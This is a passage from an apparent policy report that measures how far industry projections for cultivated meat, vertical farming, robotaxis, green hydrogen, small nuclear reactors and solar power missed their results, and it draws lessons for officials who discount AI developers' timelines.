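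In December 2021 an Israeli company reported a cost between the two estimates. Future Meat Technologies (2021) announced that it had raised $347 million, the largest investment ever in cultivated meat, from backers that included the venture arms of the food giants ADM and Tyson. It also said it was now producing chicken breast for $7.70 a pound, or about $17 a kilogram, down from just under $18 a pound six months before. Food Manufacturing's *ADM, Tyson Lead $347M Funding Round for Cultivated Protein Maker Future Meat* repeats the company's statement that it had beaten a projection from May 2021, which had allowed 18 months. By its own account, then, the company had a delay ratio below 0.5. (The same announcement priced a 110-gram breast at $1.70. At $7.70 a pound it would cost $1.87.)

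Future Meat, renamed Believer Meats, built a 200,000-square-foot factory in Wilson, North Carolina. Green Queen's *Cultivated Meat Startup Believer Meats Shuts Down After USDA Approval* gives the factory's capacity as 12,000 tonnes a year, slightly more than that of the factory in CE Delft's model, and the company's total funding as $387 million. In July 2025 the Food and Drug Administration accepted the safety assessment of the company's chicken. In October Trade & Industry Development reported that the company had finished the first phase of construction and aimed to be operating by the end of the year. The Department of Agriculture approved the label and the factory on 31 October, according to Protein Production Technology, which called Believer the only large-scale producer cleared to sell in the United States.

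Believer Meats closed in December. Gray Construction, which had built its factory, was suing over an unpaid $34 million. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reported that Believer had agreed in October to pay $22 million of this by 5 December and the rest in 2026. Gray said the first payment never came. Food Processing's *Believer Meats Shuts Down Operations* reported that the company had run out of cash and laid off its remaining staff. By May 2026 a court-appointed receiver controlled the factory, according to Bloomberg Law's *Israeli Cultivated Meat Company Gets US Bankruptcy Recognition* (2026).

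Believer met nearly every milestone an official might have tracked. It raised the money, completed the building, won both approvals and, by its own measurement, cut its costs ahead of schedule. Yet its realization rate on the 12,000 tonnes was close to zero. The $7.70 figure was never tested in the US market, because the company closed within weeks of winning the right to sell there.

### The industry in late 2026

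Investment had already fallen sharply by then. AgFunderNews puts total investment in cultivated meat at $989 million in 2021, $807 million in 2022, $177 million in 2023, $55 million in 2024 and $82.6 million in 2025.

UPSIDE is the furthest ahead of the surviving companies. In November 2026 it began selling a new chicken product to eight Californian restaurants and to university and corporate dining programmes. Ataman (2026), in *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch*, reports that the company grows cells in 20,000-litre tanks and charges caterers about the same as for premium organic chicken. The product also contains soy protein, pea fibre and olive oil. UPSIDE says it can make more than a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) a year, but Fox (2026), in *Cultivated chicken moves closer to mass production*, points out that this is capacity and that nobody has verified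 the output. A larger factory in Illinois, which might eventually have made over 30 million pounds, has been on hold since February 2024. In mid-2026 UPSIDE bid $50 million for Believer's factory. Chief executive Uma Valeti now expects to reach grocery stores "in the mid term", which is too vague to score.

Eat Just's subsidiary GOOD Meat has fared worse. In June 2022 it broke ground on a $46 million plant in Singapore that was due to open in the first quarter of 2023. In March 2024 chief executive Josh Tetrick said it would be "operational soon", but it never opened. *GOOD Meat's Singapore cultivated meat assets seized, set for auction* (Watson, 2026) reported on 3 December that a court officer had seized the equipment, including bioreactors that had never been used, and would auction it on 15 December. The company had also planned 250,000-litre bioreactors for a much larger factory. Tetrick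 acknowledged that nobody was certain they would work but said there was "a high probability of success". By 2025 he had concluded that factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars were not commercially viable.

Mark Post, whose team made the first cultivated burger in 2013, projected in 2017 that most companies would have small-scale products on the market by 2020 or 2021. In mid-2026 Mosa Meat, the Dutch company he co-founded, was waiting for approval in Britain, the European Union, Switzerland and Singapore. It raised $17.6 million in December 2025 and plans to sell beef fat as an ingredient before it sells burgers. The company says it has cut costs by a factor of 100,000 since 2013, when a 142-gram burger cost €250,000, which would put the current cost at about €8 a pound. It has also found a cheap replacement for albumin, the protein that dominated costs in CE Delft's basic scenarios.

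### Whether the sceptics overcorrected

Discounting can also go too far. In 2022 Dullaghan and Linch Zhang, a colleague at Rethink Priorities, published forecasts by six people, one of them an expert in the field. Combined, the forecasts gave a 9 percent chance that companies would sell more than 50 million tonnes of cultivated meat in 2051. In 2025 the Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked David Manheim, an economist and forecaster, and Estere Seinkmane, a biologist in the field, to evaluate the work. Both concluded that the forecasts were probably too pessimistic.

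Manheim's main complaint was that the forecasters had received cost studies like Humbird's as if they were predictions, when each described one set of conditions. One table also overstated the price of a growth factor a thousandfold by confusing grams with kilograms. The questions concerned mass-market ground beef, although new products often start as luxuries. The forecasters also had no chance to discuss their answers. Manheim added that the published 9 percent did not show that two forecasters had put the chance above 40 percent.

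The method a researcher uses to combine such answers can greatly change the result. Suppose two people say 40 percent and the other four say 3 percent (the 3 is invented). The simple average is about 15 percent. Rethink Priorities used a geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to very low answers and here produces about 8 percent. Manheim considered the method reasonable, but in this example the choice of method alone nearly halves the estimate.

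Seinkmane argued that the forecast was out of date. Regulators had approved eight products by 2025, up from one in 2022, and companies were reporting costs below $20 a kilogram. Seinkmane acknowledged that the companies had an interest in reporting low costs, and one of the figures came from work linked to Believer Meats, which closed a few months later. Dullaghan had said in 2022 that a public demonstration of more than 1,000 tonnes within two years would change his mind. UPSIDE's announced capacity in November 2026 was less than half that.

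The evaluation therefore supports a higher estimate for 2051 but not the companies' own dates. Manheim agreed that the evidence did not support the industry's optimistic projections for the next decade or two. He also thought the 2022 forecast had reduced charitable funding for cultivated meat, which would have made its pessimism partly self-fulfilling. A published discount could have a similar effect.

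### Approvals, money and biology

Bruce Friedrich, whose 2018 projection for the Good Food Institute was among the nine correct ones, blames money and regulators. In *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (2026), he argues that if cultivated meat never matches conventional prices, the cause will be poor execution, not impossible science. A handful of American states have banned its sale, and he writes that some approvals took years after the reviews were finished. An analyst who had read five companies' cost models told him that all five could match or beat animal meat on price at their current performance if they produced in commercial-scale factories. This is another conditional projection, and Believer and GOOD Meat failed to meet its condition.

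The 80 failed projections had all missed by January 2022, and 2021 was the industry's best year for investment, so the later shortage of money can't explain them. Slow approvals may explain some, since only Singapore allowed sales before 2023 and a finished product could have been waiting elsewhere. But slow approvals can't explain the three failed price projections. Even in Singapore, where Eat Just had permission to sell, it sold nuggets at a loss and could not keep one club supplied. Up to 2021 the main obstacle was growing cells cheaply and in quantity. A former cultivated meat scientist, commenting on Dullaghan's results, also said the core technical problems were much harder than most people knew or would admit.

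After 2022 the causes are more mixed. Believer had a factory and approval, so its immediate problem was running out of money, though slower approval will have used up some of that money. Mosa Meat still can't sell in the markets where it has applied for approval, whatever its costs. UPSIDE has had American approval since June 2023 and was held back by production.

Funding problems are also hard to separate from biological ones, because the biology determines how much money a company needs. Cells that grow slowly and die from contamination require large sterile plants, and investors stopped paying for them. Steven Finn, an investor in cultivated seafood, told AgFunderNews that chicken makes little sense as a first product because conventional chicken costs about a dollar a pound "on a good day". He still backs cultivated bluefin tuna, which competes with a far more expensive conventional product.

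Leading AI developers have raised far more money than the cultivated meat industry ever did, so delays like Believer's, which more cash might have prevented, are a poor guide to delays in AI. The industry's missed forecasts from before 2022 are a better guide, because investors were still generous then and the process did not yet work at scale.

The price of UPSIDE's product alone will not settle the argument between CE Delft and Humbird. If cells made up a quarter of the product and soy protein the rest, the cells would add only about $9 to the cost of each kilogram sold, even at Humbird's $37 a kilogram. To test Humbird's estimate, an outsider would need to know the share of cells in the chicken, what those cells cost to grow, and how much of the million pounds UPSIDE sells.

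## Vertical farming: forecasts against results

Vertical farms grow crops indoors in stacked layers under electric lamps, with water or mist carrying nutrients to the roots. They can harvest all year and use far less water than fields. Unlike cultivated meat, their produce reached supermarkets early. By March 2021 AeroFarms, a company in Newark, New Jersey, was selling salad greens through Whole Foods and Amazon Fresh. Venture capitalists have put more than $10 billion into the industry since 2015, according to *Technology adoption in the vertical farming industry* (Bartlett, Carmel and colleagues, 2026). Many of the companies they backed could grow lettuce but have since failed.

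### The cost of replacing sunlight

Vertical farms have to pay for the light that field farmers get free from the sun. Bartlett and colleagues put electricity at 40 to 50 percent of a vertical farm's operating costs and labour at 25 to 30 percent. The company must also pay for the building, racks and lamps. In 2022 Georgia's governor announced that 80 Acres Farms, an Ohio company, would invest $120 million in a single new site (Wenk 2026, *Vertical farming startup shuts down metro Atlanta operations*). Shoppers can buy field lettuce instead, which limits what vertical farms can charge. AeroFarms said in 2021 that its greens sold for about the same price as field-grown organic greens.

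An investor could have estimated the cost of the light from AeroFarms' own figures before the company went bankrupt. Its chief technology officer, Buelow (2019), in *Designing LED Lighting Solutions for New Applications*, worked through an example that used 17,520 megawatt-hours a year, which is two megawatts running day and night. The electricity cost $1.4 million, or 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. AeroFarms put the capacity of its Newark farm at up to 2 million pounds a year, about 907,000 kilograms, in the newspaper profile *What's this farm doing in the middle of Newark?* If a farm of that size had the lighting in Buelow's example, then:

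17,520,000 kWh ÷ 907,000 kg = 19.3 kWh per kilogram

19.3 kWh × $0.08 = $1.55 per kilogram

This figure is rough because the example may describe a larger or smaller farm. It would be higher if the harvest fell below the maximum or if the power needed for cooling were included.

AeroFarms expected $4 million in sales from Newark in 2021 (Pressman, 2021, *Why scooter startup Bird may be worth $2.3 billion–or more*). At the full harvest, that is $4.41 a kilogram, so light at $1.55 a kilogram would have taken 35 percent of revenue. (The share would be the same at half the harvest, because the cost of light and the revenue per kilogram would both double.) If electricity was 40 to 50 percent of operating costs, those costs were between $3.10 and $3.90 a kilogram. That left roughly $0.50 to $1.30 a kilogram to pay for the building and equipment, or at most about $1.2 million a year, which would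 repay $24 million over twenty years without interest.

Better lamps help, but slowly. AeroFarms said it had made its lamps 59 percent more efficient in five years. Another gain of that size would cut the $1.55 to about $0.97. The company also cited Haitz's Law, a trend in which the light from each LED rises 20-fold in a decade and its cost falls 10-fold. This makes lamps cheaper to buy, but their electricity use can't keep falling at that rate, because no lamp can turn more than 100 percent of its power into light. In Buelow's example, newer lamps cut electricity use by 11 percent and took eight years to pay for themselves.

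### AeroFarms' projections

In March 2021 AeroFarms agreed to merge with Spring Valley Acquisition Corp., a shell company that had already sold shares to the public. The deal valued AeroFarms at $1.2 billion, 300 times its expected sales that year. Companies that went public this way often published detailed financial forecasts, which are rare in an ordinary share sale. (Researchers have since compared many such forecasts with results, and American regulators have tightened the rules.)

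On a conference call about its deal with Spring Valley, AeroFarms (2021) said it would start production at a new farm in Danville, Virginia, in the second quarter of 2022, then build 15 more farms, three a year. Spring Valley's head, Chris Sorrells, said the farms could earn high returns "without any significant technology breakthrough". AeroFarms expected positive EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) in the second half of 2024. EBITDA leaves out the cost of building the farms, so a company can reach that target and still never repay its investors.

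The revenue projections come from Shah (2021), *Is AeroFarms Stock a Good Buy After SV Merger Approval?*; SWFI's *Leafy Greens AeroFarms Goes Public via SPAC*, for 2022; and an article on AeroFarms' website, for 2025.

| Year | Projected revenue | Projected EBITDA | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $4 million | −$39 million | The merger fell through |
| 2022 | $13 million | | |
| 2024 | $163 million | Positive in the second half | The company had gone bankrupt in 2023 and now relied on Danville |
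| 2025 | $330 million | $82 million | Shutdown notice in December |
| 2026 | $553 million | $193 million | New owner in April |

(Pressman gave the 2026 EBITDA as $332 million, but that doesn't fit the margin in the mid-30s that the company projected.)

The revenue projection depended on each tower earning more, as well as on new farms. *SPACtrac Report* (Gomes, 2021), an analysis from a firm that Spring Valley paid, reported that the number of growing towers would rise from 48 in 2021 to 1,248 in 2026. With 26 times as many towers and 138 times the revenue, each tower would have to earn about $443,000 a year instead of $83,000. Larger towers, or a 2021 farm running below full capacity, could have accounted for part of the gap. But the greens already sold at organic prices, so most of the increase would have had to come from growing more in each tower. AeroFarms said its yields had risen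 23 percent in the past year. Five years at that pace would have brought yields to 2.8 times their starting level, while the projection required 5.3 times the revenue per tower.

Spring Valley's shareholders approved the merger in August 2021, but so many of them took their money back that the deal fell short of its minimum cash, and the two companies called it off that autumn. AeroFarms' plan for 16 new farms depended on money it never received, and it built only one of them, or about 6 percent. The missing cash probably explains much of that shortfall, but it doesn't explain why the Danville farm had trouble covering its costs.

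In August 2025 AeroFarms (2025) announced new funding, and its chief executive, Molly Montgomery, said the company had shown that vertical farming could be profitable. Four months later it warned of a shutdown. In a follow-up letter to Virginia officials, AeroFarms (2026) explained that its largest investor had unexpectedly withdrawn and that the remaining 127 employees would lose their jobs if it closed. Short-term loans kept the farm going until an affiliate of the investment firm Palm Ventures bought the company in April 2026. Inklebarger (2026), in *Indoor ag firm AeroFarms finds new lifeline with Palm Ventures*, quotes the company as saying that the deal "significantly reduces AeroFarms' debt". This fits the estimate above, in which a farm covers its running costs but has little left to repay those who financed its construction. An outsider can't confirm that this was true of AeroFarms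 without seeing its accounts.

### Plenty, Bowery and AppHarvest

Plenty, a Californian company, raised more than $940 million, and investors once valued it at $1.9 billion. AgFunderNews' *Progress report* (2025) says Plenty closed its farm in Compton, near Los Angeles, in 2024 after years of promising to open it. By January 2025 the company was negotiating a rescue that would value its existing shares at less than $15 million, and it filed for bankruptcy that March.

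Bowery Farming had reached a valuation of $2.3 billion, according to Move the Needle's *Whatever happened to the vertical farming revolution?* (2026), but it shut down in November 2024. A valuation is a kind of forecast, since investors pay such prices only if they expect large profits, and this one was almost entirely wrong. The case also casts some doubt on the idea that the technology worked. A former employee told AgFunderNews that pathogens were the main killer of commercial farms and that plant disease had worsened Bowery's financial difficulties.

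AppHarvest, in Kentucky, often appears on lists of failed vertical farms, including the one by Bartlett and colleagues, but it ran greenhouses lit mostly by the sun. It also went public by merging with a shell company. IPO Edge's *The AgTech Revolution is Underway in Appalachia with AppHarvest* gives its projections as $25 million in revenue in 2021, $246 million in 2024 and positive EBITDA in 2023. In January 2021 AppHarvest announced a goal of 12 farms by the end of 2025.

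In August 2021, AppHarvest told Kentucky legislators that development of its new farms was ahead of schedule (AppHarvest, 2021). The company lost $166 million that year and filed for bankruptcy in July 2023, the year it had expected to turn a profit before building costs. Legislators who judged it by construction dates would have thought it was doing well, and officials tracking Believer Meats' milestones might have thought the same of that company. AppHarvest's failure also shows that expensive electricity can't fully explain the sector's losses. Greenhouse companies like AppHarvest avoid most of the lighting bill but still have to pay workers and cover the cost of large buildings.

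### What the survivors sell

AgFunderNews profiled eight of the leafy-greens companies that had raised the most money between 2019 and 2022. By August 2026, five of them had closed or gone through insolvency. The latest was 80 Acres, which shut down that month after a buyer pulled out. It had looked healthy in early 2025, when it raised $115 million and took over three farms from a competitor. Its $120 million site in Georgia, which was supposed to employ 150 people, was finished but never opened. Chief executive Mike Zelkind told Wenk that the company had "proven that vertical farming can work at scale", and it did supply more than 18,000 shops.

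Several of the remaining companies have moved away from ordinary lettuce. AeroFarms sells microgreens, which are vegetables harvested as seedlings, and added arugula and broccoli to its range in August 2026 (AeroFarms, 2026). Oishii grows strawberries and raised $150 million in 2024, more than any other vertical farm that year. GoodLeaf still grows leafy greens, but in Canada, where winter stops most outdoor production.

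Others sell equipment or services. SweGreen, a Swedish company, installs small farms inside supermarkets and restaurants for a subscription fee and uses heat from the lamps to warm the shops. LettUs Grow, in Britain, sells misting equipment to greenhouse growers. Cheap energy has not guaranteed success. GrowUp Farms put its British farm next to a bioenergy plant, and one of its investors said this let it sell at prices competitive with traditional farming, but Bartlett and colleagues list GrowUp Group among companies that went bankrupt, liquidated or cut back production.

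They conclude that the survivors did well by buying only technology that paid for itself. The evidence for this is thin. They sent their survey to 90 companies and got nine replies, and they chose their three case studies partly for profitable growth. They also excluded bankrupt firms, which may have been just as careful about what they bought.

### Late or uneconomic

A technology can be late, meaning it doesn't yet work well enough to sell, or uneconomic, meaning it works but costs more than buyers will pay. Cultivated meat was both before 2022, as Eat Just's nuggets showed. Vertical farming was mainly uneconomic, although Bowery also had trouble with disease.

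Correcting the dates would have been little use to an official assessing AeroFarms in March 2021. Applying the median delay ratio of about 3 from the failed cultivated meat projections would have moved Danville's projected opening from a little over a year away to autumn 2024. That correction would have been too large, because AeroFarms was already relying on the farm when it came out of bankruptcy in 2023. The same ratio would have moved the date for positive EBITDA from late 2024 to about 2031, but the official would still have expected a profitable company with 16 new farms and half a billion dollars in sales. More time helps an uneconomic technology only if its costs fall or people become willing to pay more for what it produces.

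An AI developer could make the same kind of error. Its system might reach the projected ability on schedule but cost too much to run for the uses the developer described. An agency that had discounted only the timeline projection would then have prepared for widespread use that did not happen.

To catch this, an official needs to know the full cost of an existing product at current performance and the price buyers pay for it. On the March 2021 call, Sorrells said AeroFarms was "proving out unit economics at scale", meaning that each farm could make money on what it grew. At the time, the company expected to lose $39 million that year on $4 million of sales. Much of that loss may have come from research and preparing new farms, so the total doesn't show whether Newark itself made money. Separate accounts for Newark would have shown this, and the farm had been selling greens long enough to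 have them.

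## Driverless cars, green hydrogen and small reactors

Cultivated meat and vertical farming were both young industries competing with cheap food, so their records may be a poor guide to other technologies. Developers of driverless cars, green hydrogen and small nuclear reactors also projected dates and quantities that anyone can now check. Most of these projections were far off too, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in 13 American metropolitan areas.

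### Waymo and Tesla

In March 2018 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, agreed to buy electric cars from Jaguar. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) said the two companies would put up to 20,000 of them on the road in the first two years of production, enough for "a potential one million trips per day". Waymo (2018) gave the same numbers but promised the cars only "in the next few years". According to Fortune (2018), the cars would start joining the fleet in 2020, so the latest reasonable deadline for the 20,000 cars is the end of 2022.

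Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg estimates ranging from more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco to a few dozen in Denver. The estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars, or 18 percent of the 20,000.

The number of trips fell further short. California's regulator collects ride counts, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. San Francisco and Los Angeles had more than 2,100 cars between them, so each car averaged at most about 24 rides a day. The 2018 plan had assumed 50. If Waymo's cars elsewhere were equally busy, the company gave just under 90,000 rides a day nationally. Herger's headline raises the possibility of 4 million rides a month, which would be about 133,000 a day. On these estimates,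 Waymo has reached between 9 and 13 percent of the million rides a day it had planned.

An official who knew in 2018 exactly how many cars Waymo would own, and trusted the rest of the plan, would have expected 180,000 trips a day. Empty driving explains part of the difference between that figure and the actual number of trips. Between July and September, Waymo's cars in California drove nearly 48 percent of their miles without a passenger.

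Waymo has not yet reached the million trips a day it projected. It allowed itself at most 4.8 years and has now taken 8.7, so the delay ratio is already above 1.8. Its Californian rides in September were up 50 percent on a year earlier. If the whole company kept growing at that rate, it would reach a million trips a day in 2031 or 2032, and the ratio would end up close to 3. Growth in California has slowed since the spring, which would push the date back, but expansion could bring it forward. Within a week in October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

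Waymo also planned to open a taxi service in Phoenix by the end of 2018. It opened one that December with employees behind the wheel, and began offering rides without them to the general public in October 2020. The delay ratio is 0.9 if the service with employees counts and 3.3 if it doesn't, so which launch one counts affects the result more than any refinement of the arithmetic.

Tesla's record is worse. In October 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Tesla missed that date, and Musk gave new dates for self-driving almost every year afterwards. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla gave its first paid rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, in a small number of cars, each with an employee in the passenger seat. If those rides fulfilled the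 2019 promise, the ratio is 3.6. It is 4.0 if the promise was fulfilled in January 2026, when Musk announced the first Austin rides with no employee in the car. Neither ratio accounts for the number of cars promised.

Driverless cars are the closest of these sectors to AI because they run on software that learns from data. They also show the risk of officials treating a missed date as proof that a technology will never come, which would have been an easy conclusion to draw by 2021. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo reported 201 collisions in California, counting any contact however minor, and its remote staff stepped in to help its cars 161,824 times. California needed people who could make sense of those reports, whether the cars came in 2020 or in 2026.

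Waymo also survived, while General Motors stopped funding Cruise, its own robotaxi company, in December 2024. A ratio taken from Waymo alone therefore understates the sector's delays.

### Hydrogen plants that did not open

Most hydrogen comes from fossil fuels. Green hydrogen comes from splitting water with renewable electricity in a machine called an electrolyser. Companies measure the size of a green hydrogen plant by the electrical power its electrolysers can draw.

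Nobody had searched systematically for cultivated meat projections. For hydrogen, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has a database of announced projects, each with the same reference number across editions. Odenweller and Ueckerdt (2025), in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, used the 2021, 2022 and 2023 editions to follow 190 projects due to open in 2023. They checked 524 entries by hand, covering at least 90 percent of the capacity due in 2022 and 2023, and looked up what had become of each project. They did not search for projects missing from the database, so the true success rate could be somewhat higher.

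In 2021, developers had announced 4.3 gigawatts of green hydrogen capacity for 2023. That figure fell to 2.6 gigawatts in 2022 and 1.0 in 2023. Developers finished 0.3 gigawatts on time, 7 percent of what they had announced in 2021. The on-time rate for capacity due in 2022 was 6 percent.

The 7 percent figure overstates how accurate the 2021 announcements were. Of the capacity announced that year for 2023, almost none opened on schedule, 86 percent was late and 14 percent disappeared from the database. Of the capacity announced in 2022, 3 percent was on time. That is less than 0.1 gigawatts, so most of the 0.3 gigawatts that opened must have come from projects that developers added to the 2023 list later.

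Odenweller and Ueckerdt think some developers announce plants they don't expect to build, to attract attention or subsidies. No plant opened on time if its backers had not made a final investment decision by 2022. But such announcements can't fully explain the missed schedules. Among projects that had made that decision or were under construction in 2022, only 8 percent of the capacity was finished on schedule, even though the developers had committed money and were a year or so from the planned opening.

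A shortage of subsidies better explains the projects that never got that far. The researchers estimated that building everything announced for 2030 would take about $1.3 trillion in subsidies if governments did not charge for carbon emissions, and governments had announced $308 billion. Many of the announcements were in effect projections that depended on public money nobody had promised.

The pandemic, Europe's energy crisis and rising interest rates hit the industry in these years, and Odenweller and Ueckerdt wrote that it was too early to tell whether the failures were exceptional. Later figures suggest they were not exceptional. In *Hydrogen project evaluation*, written for the Austrian university IT:U, Ueckerdt reports that developers delivered 0.5 of the 12.5 gigawatts they had announced a year earlier, or 4 percent.

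Yet the industry is growing fast. IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026) reports that installed capacity doubled in 2025 to more than 4 gigawatts, mainly because several large Chinese plants opened. This gives a rough delay ratio for the whole sector. In 2021 developers expected a total of 7.1 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2023, two years away. Four years later the total was a little over 4, so the ratio was already above 2. About 2.5 gigawatts more is due in 2026, which would still leave the total short even if all of it opened on time. A government that had used the 7 percent figure to discount the 2021 total by 93 percent would have expected about half a gigawatt. That would have been far too pessimistic by 2025, because 7 percent is the share that opened on time, and many of the other plants were only delayed.

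In *Only a small fraction of the total project pipeline can realistically start*, the IEA sorted hydrogen projects by status, size, location and intended customer, which is more careful than multiplying the announced total by one number. Developers had announced about 37 million tonnes of low-emissions hydrogen a year for 2030, including hydrogen made from fossil fuels with carbon capture. The IEA counted little more than 3 million tonnes of new production as almost certain, and a further 6 million as having strong potential. Within a year, the announced total had fallen to 27 million tonnes.

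### NuScale's plant in Idaho

NuScale, an Oregon company, designs small modular nuclear reactors, whose units can be built in a factory and shipped to the site. In December 2014 its chief commercial officer told a House subcommittee that a plant of twelve 50-megawatt units would be operating commercially in Idaho in 2024 (McGough 2014, *The Future of Nuclear Energy*). McGough said the plant would cost about $3 billion and the first unit would take under 36 months to build. The buyer was UAMPS, a group that supplies power to towns in Utah and neighbouring states.

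Much of the public account of what went wrong comes from critics, and several of the news reports can be traced to one of them, David Schlissel, an analyst who has testified as an expert witness in many utility cases. Some of the critics' figures are more reliable than others.

NuScale's project first had a target power price of $55 per megawatt-hour, according to E&E News' *NuScale cancels first-of-a-kind nuclear project as costs surge*, and in 2021 NuScale promised $58. Energy Connects' *First US Small Nuke Project Canceled After Costs Climb 53%* credits the later figure of $89 to the institute where Schlissel works, but World Energy says NuScale announced it in January 2023. Canary Media's *Future of small reactors at stake as NuScale deal flops* attributes the increase to more expensive materials, inflation and high interest rates.

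The construction cost also checks out. Schlissel (2026), in *Why New Reactors Are The Wrong Tools For Decarbonization*, puts it at $20,130 per kilowatt in 2023, or $9.3 billion for the 462-megawatt plant then planned. McGough's $3 billion for 600 megawatts was $5,000 per kilowatt, although it may have left out some financing and inflation that the later figure includes. Schlissel's starting figure, $6,833 per kilowatt for 2015, is higher than McGough's, so he didn't exaggerate the increase by starting low.

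Schlissel's dates are harder to confirm. He says NuScale originally promised electricity by 2015 or 2016. IEER (2023), another critic, says that until at least 2010 the company expected to submit its design to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2012. The 39-month review the commission later planned would then have lasted into 2015 or 2016, before construction could start. NuScale may at first have planned to file even earlier, but the 2014 testimony is a firmer starting point for measuring the delay.

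NuScale's projected dates kept slipping. When the company filed its design around the start of 2017, its chief executive still gave 2024, according to Power Magazine's *NuScale Poised to Submit Nation's First-Ever SMR Design Certification Application to NRC*. The same month, the industry's trade association gave 2026 in NEI's *NuScale Makes History with Filing for SMR Design Approval*. By 2023, the first unit was due in 2029 and the whole plant in 2030. Over nearly nine years, the projected wait for the first unit fell from about ten years to about six.

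McGough had told Congress that the commission's review time was one of the project's biggest remaining risks. The commission accepted the application in March 2017 and finished its technical review in August 2020, about 41 months later, which was close to its plan. NuScale had also filed on the schedule it projected in 2014. Most of the delay had other causes. The Idaho plant was now to use 77-megawatt units instead of the 50-megawatt version the commission had reviewed, and nobody had yet applied for a licence to build it.

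The partners cancelled the project on 8 November 2023. UAMPS's *Carbon Free Power Project* says that the project was unlikely to find enough subscribers, and that the licence application had been on track for January 2024. Customers had to commit to 80 percent of the power, and several towns had pulled out as the cost rose. The reactor was late and uneconomic. As with Believer Meats, an official who watched the licensing milestones would have seen little wrong until the end.

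The projections for rival designs are all still unresolved. According to Schlissel in April 2026, the Natrium reactor backed by Bill Gates has slipped from 2028 to 2030, and its estimated cost per kilowatt has risen 2.5 times. X-energy's plant in Washington State has slipped from 2027 or 2028 to September 2033. These figures come from an opponent.

Schlissel reports that China's small reactor at Shidao Bay took 12 years instead of 4, that Russia's two ship-borne reactors took 13 years each instead of 3, and that Argentina expects its own to take 13 instead of 4. These times are 3.0 to 4.3 times as long as projected. Schlissel is an advocate, but he had little room to pick cases that suited him, because hardly any other small reactors of the new kind exist. The US government's Energy Information Administration adds an optimism factor to its own cost estimates for new reactor types.

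### What goes with a larger error

| Sector | Projection | Result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivated meat | 90 dated projections of sales | 10 right | Delay about 3, among a sample of the misses |
| Vertical farming | AeroFarms, 2021: 16 new farms | One built | Realization 6% |
| Driverless cars | Waymo, 2018: Phoenix taxi service that year | December 2018 with employees driving, October 2020 without | Delay 0.9 or 3.3 |
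| Driverless cars | Waymo, 2018: a million trips a day by 2022 | Roughly 90,000 to 130,000 in September 2026 | Delay over 1.8 |
| Driverless cars | Tesla, 2019: robotaxis in 2020 | First paid rides June 2025 | Delay 3.6 |
| Green hydrogen | 4.3 gigawatts to open in 2023 | 0.3 gigawatts | Realization 7% |
| Green hydrogen | 7.1 gigawatts running by end of 2023 | Just over 4 at end of 2025 | Delay over 2 |
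| Small reactors | NuScale, 2014: Idaho plant running in 2024 | Cancelled in 2023, when the first unit was due in 2029 | Realization 0%; delay 1.5 on the last schedule |

So the food sectors were not unusual. But it would be a mistake to apply this table's ratio of 3 everywhere, because people mostly track projections in industries that have disappointed them. The ratio also makes delays on long projections look smaller. NuScale's 1.5 looks much better than Tesla's 3.6, but NuScale's first unit was running at least five years late when the partners gave up, and Tesla's first rides were four and a half years late. An agency deciding when to hire inspectors needs to know the delay in years.

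New technology seems to make the error larger, as RAND found with the chemical plants it studied. IEA data allow an unusually good comparison between electrolysers and plants that make low-emissions hydrogen from natural gas and capture the carbon dioxide. Large plants with carbon capture have run for several years. About 20 percent of the carbon capture capacity is set to miss its developers' dates, against more than half of the electrolyser capacity. Both kinds of plant make the same product and need subsidies. The comparison isn't perfect, since carbon capture has recently had its own delays with pipelines and storage.

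Projects that depend on many steps also slip more. A hydrogen plant needs working electrolysers, a power supply, a buyer and usually a subsidy. If each of these has an even chance of being ready on time, independently of the others, all four will be ready about 6 percent of the time, which is close to what Odenweller and Ueckerdt found. Developers could therefore have a 6 percent success rate without lying, just by quoting dates that hold if everything goes to plan.

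Permits matter less than developers say, at least in these cases, and whether approval comes in stages may matter more than how quickly it comes. NuScale could not sell any power until it had every approval for a whole plant. Waymo gets permission area by area. When California approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties in August 2026, the company was already carrying passengers in some of them.

That difference also affects how soon a developer learns its real costs. Waymo has sold rides since 2018, so it could measure how many trips a car makes in a day. NuScale's customers had no plant to check its estimates against, and learned the price of its power when those estimates were revised, eight years after McGough's testimony. Early sales protect an official from relying on wrong dates, but they don't prove that the business is viable, as AeroFarms' bankruptcy showed.

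## Where projections were too pessimistic: solar power and the cost of regulation

Nearly every developer in those five sectors promised too much, but not every new technology falls short of its projections. For years the IEA, academic modellers and market analysts forecast higher costs and slower growth for solar power than the industry achieved. Estimates of what a regulation will cost also tend to be too high, though for other reasons. Most of the solar forecasters didn't make solar panels and had little to gain from pessimistic figures, whereas a firm that opposes a rule gains by making it look expensive.

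### Forecasts of solar power

In 2018 the main scenario in the IEA's yearly outlook had solar installations shrinking to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added more than 600 gigawatts in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how, over several editions, the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest figures, then projected that yearly installations would stay at about that level.

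The agency has a partial defence, because its scenarios are conditional projections. The 2018 scenario assumed only the policies that governments had adopted or announced, and governments could later do more. But commercial analysts, who do publish forecasts, also underestimated installations. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 BloombergNEF expected 124 to 157 gigawatts of installations in 2021, a range it later raised to 160 to 209. Its competitor Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to level off at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024, a level the industry had already passed.

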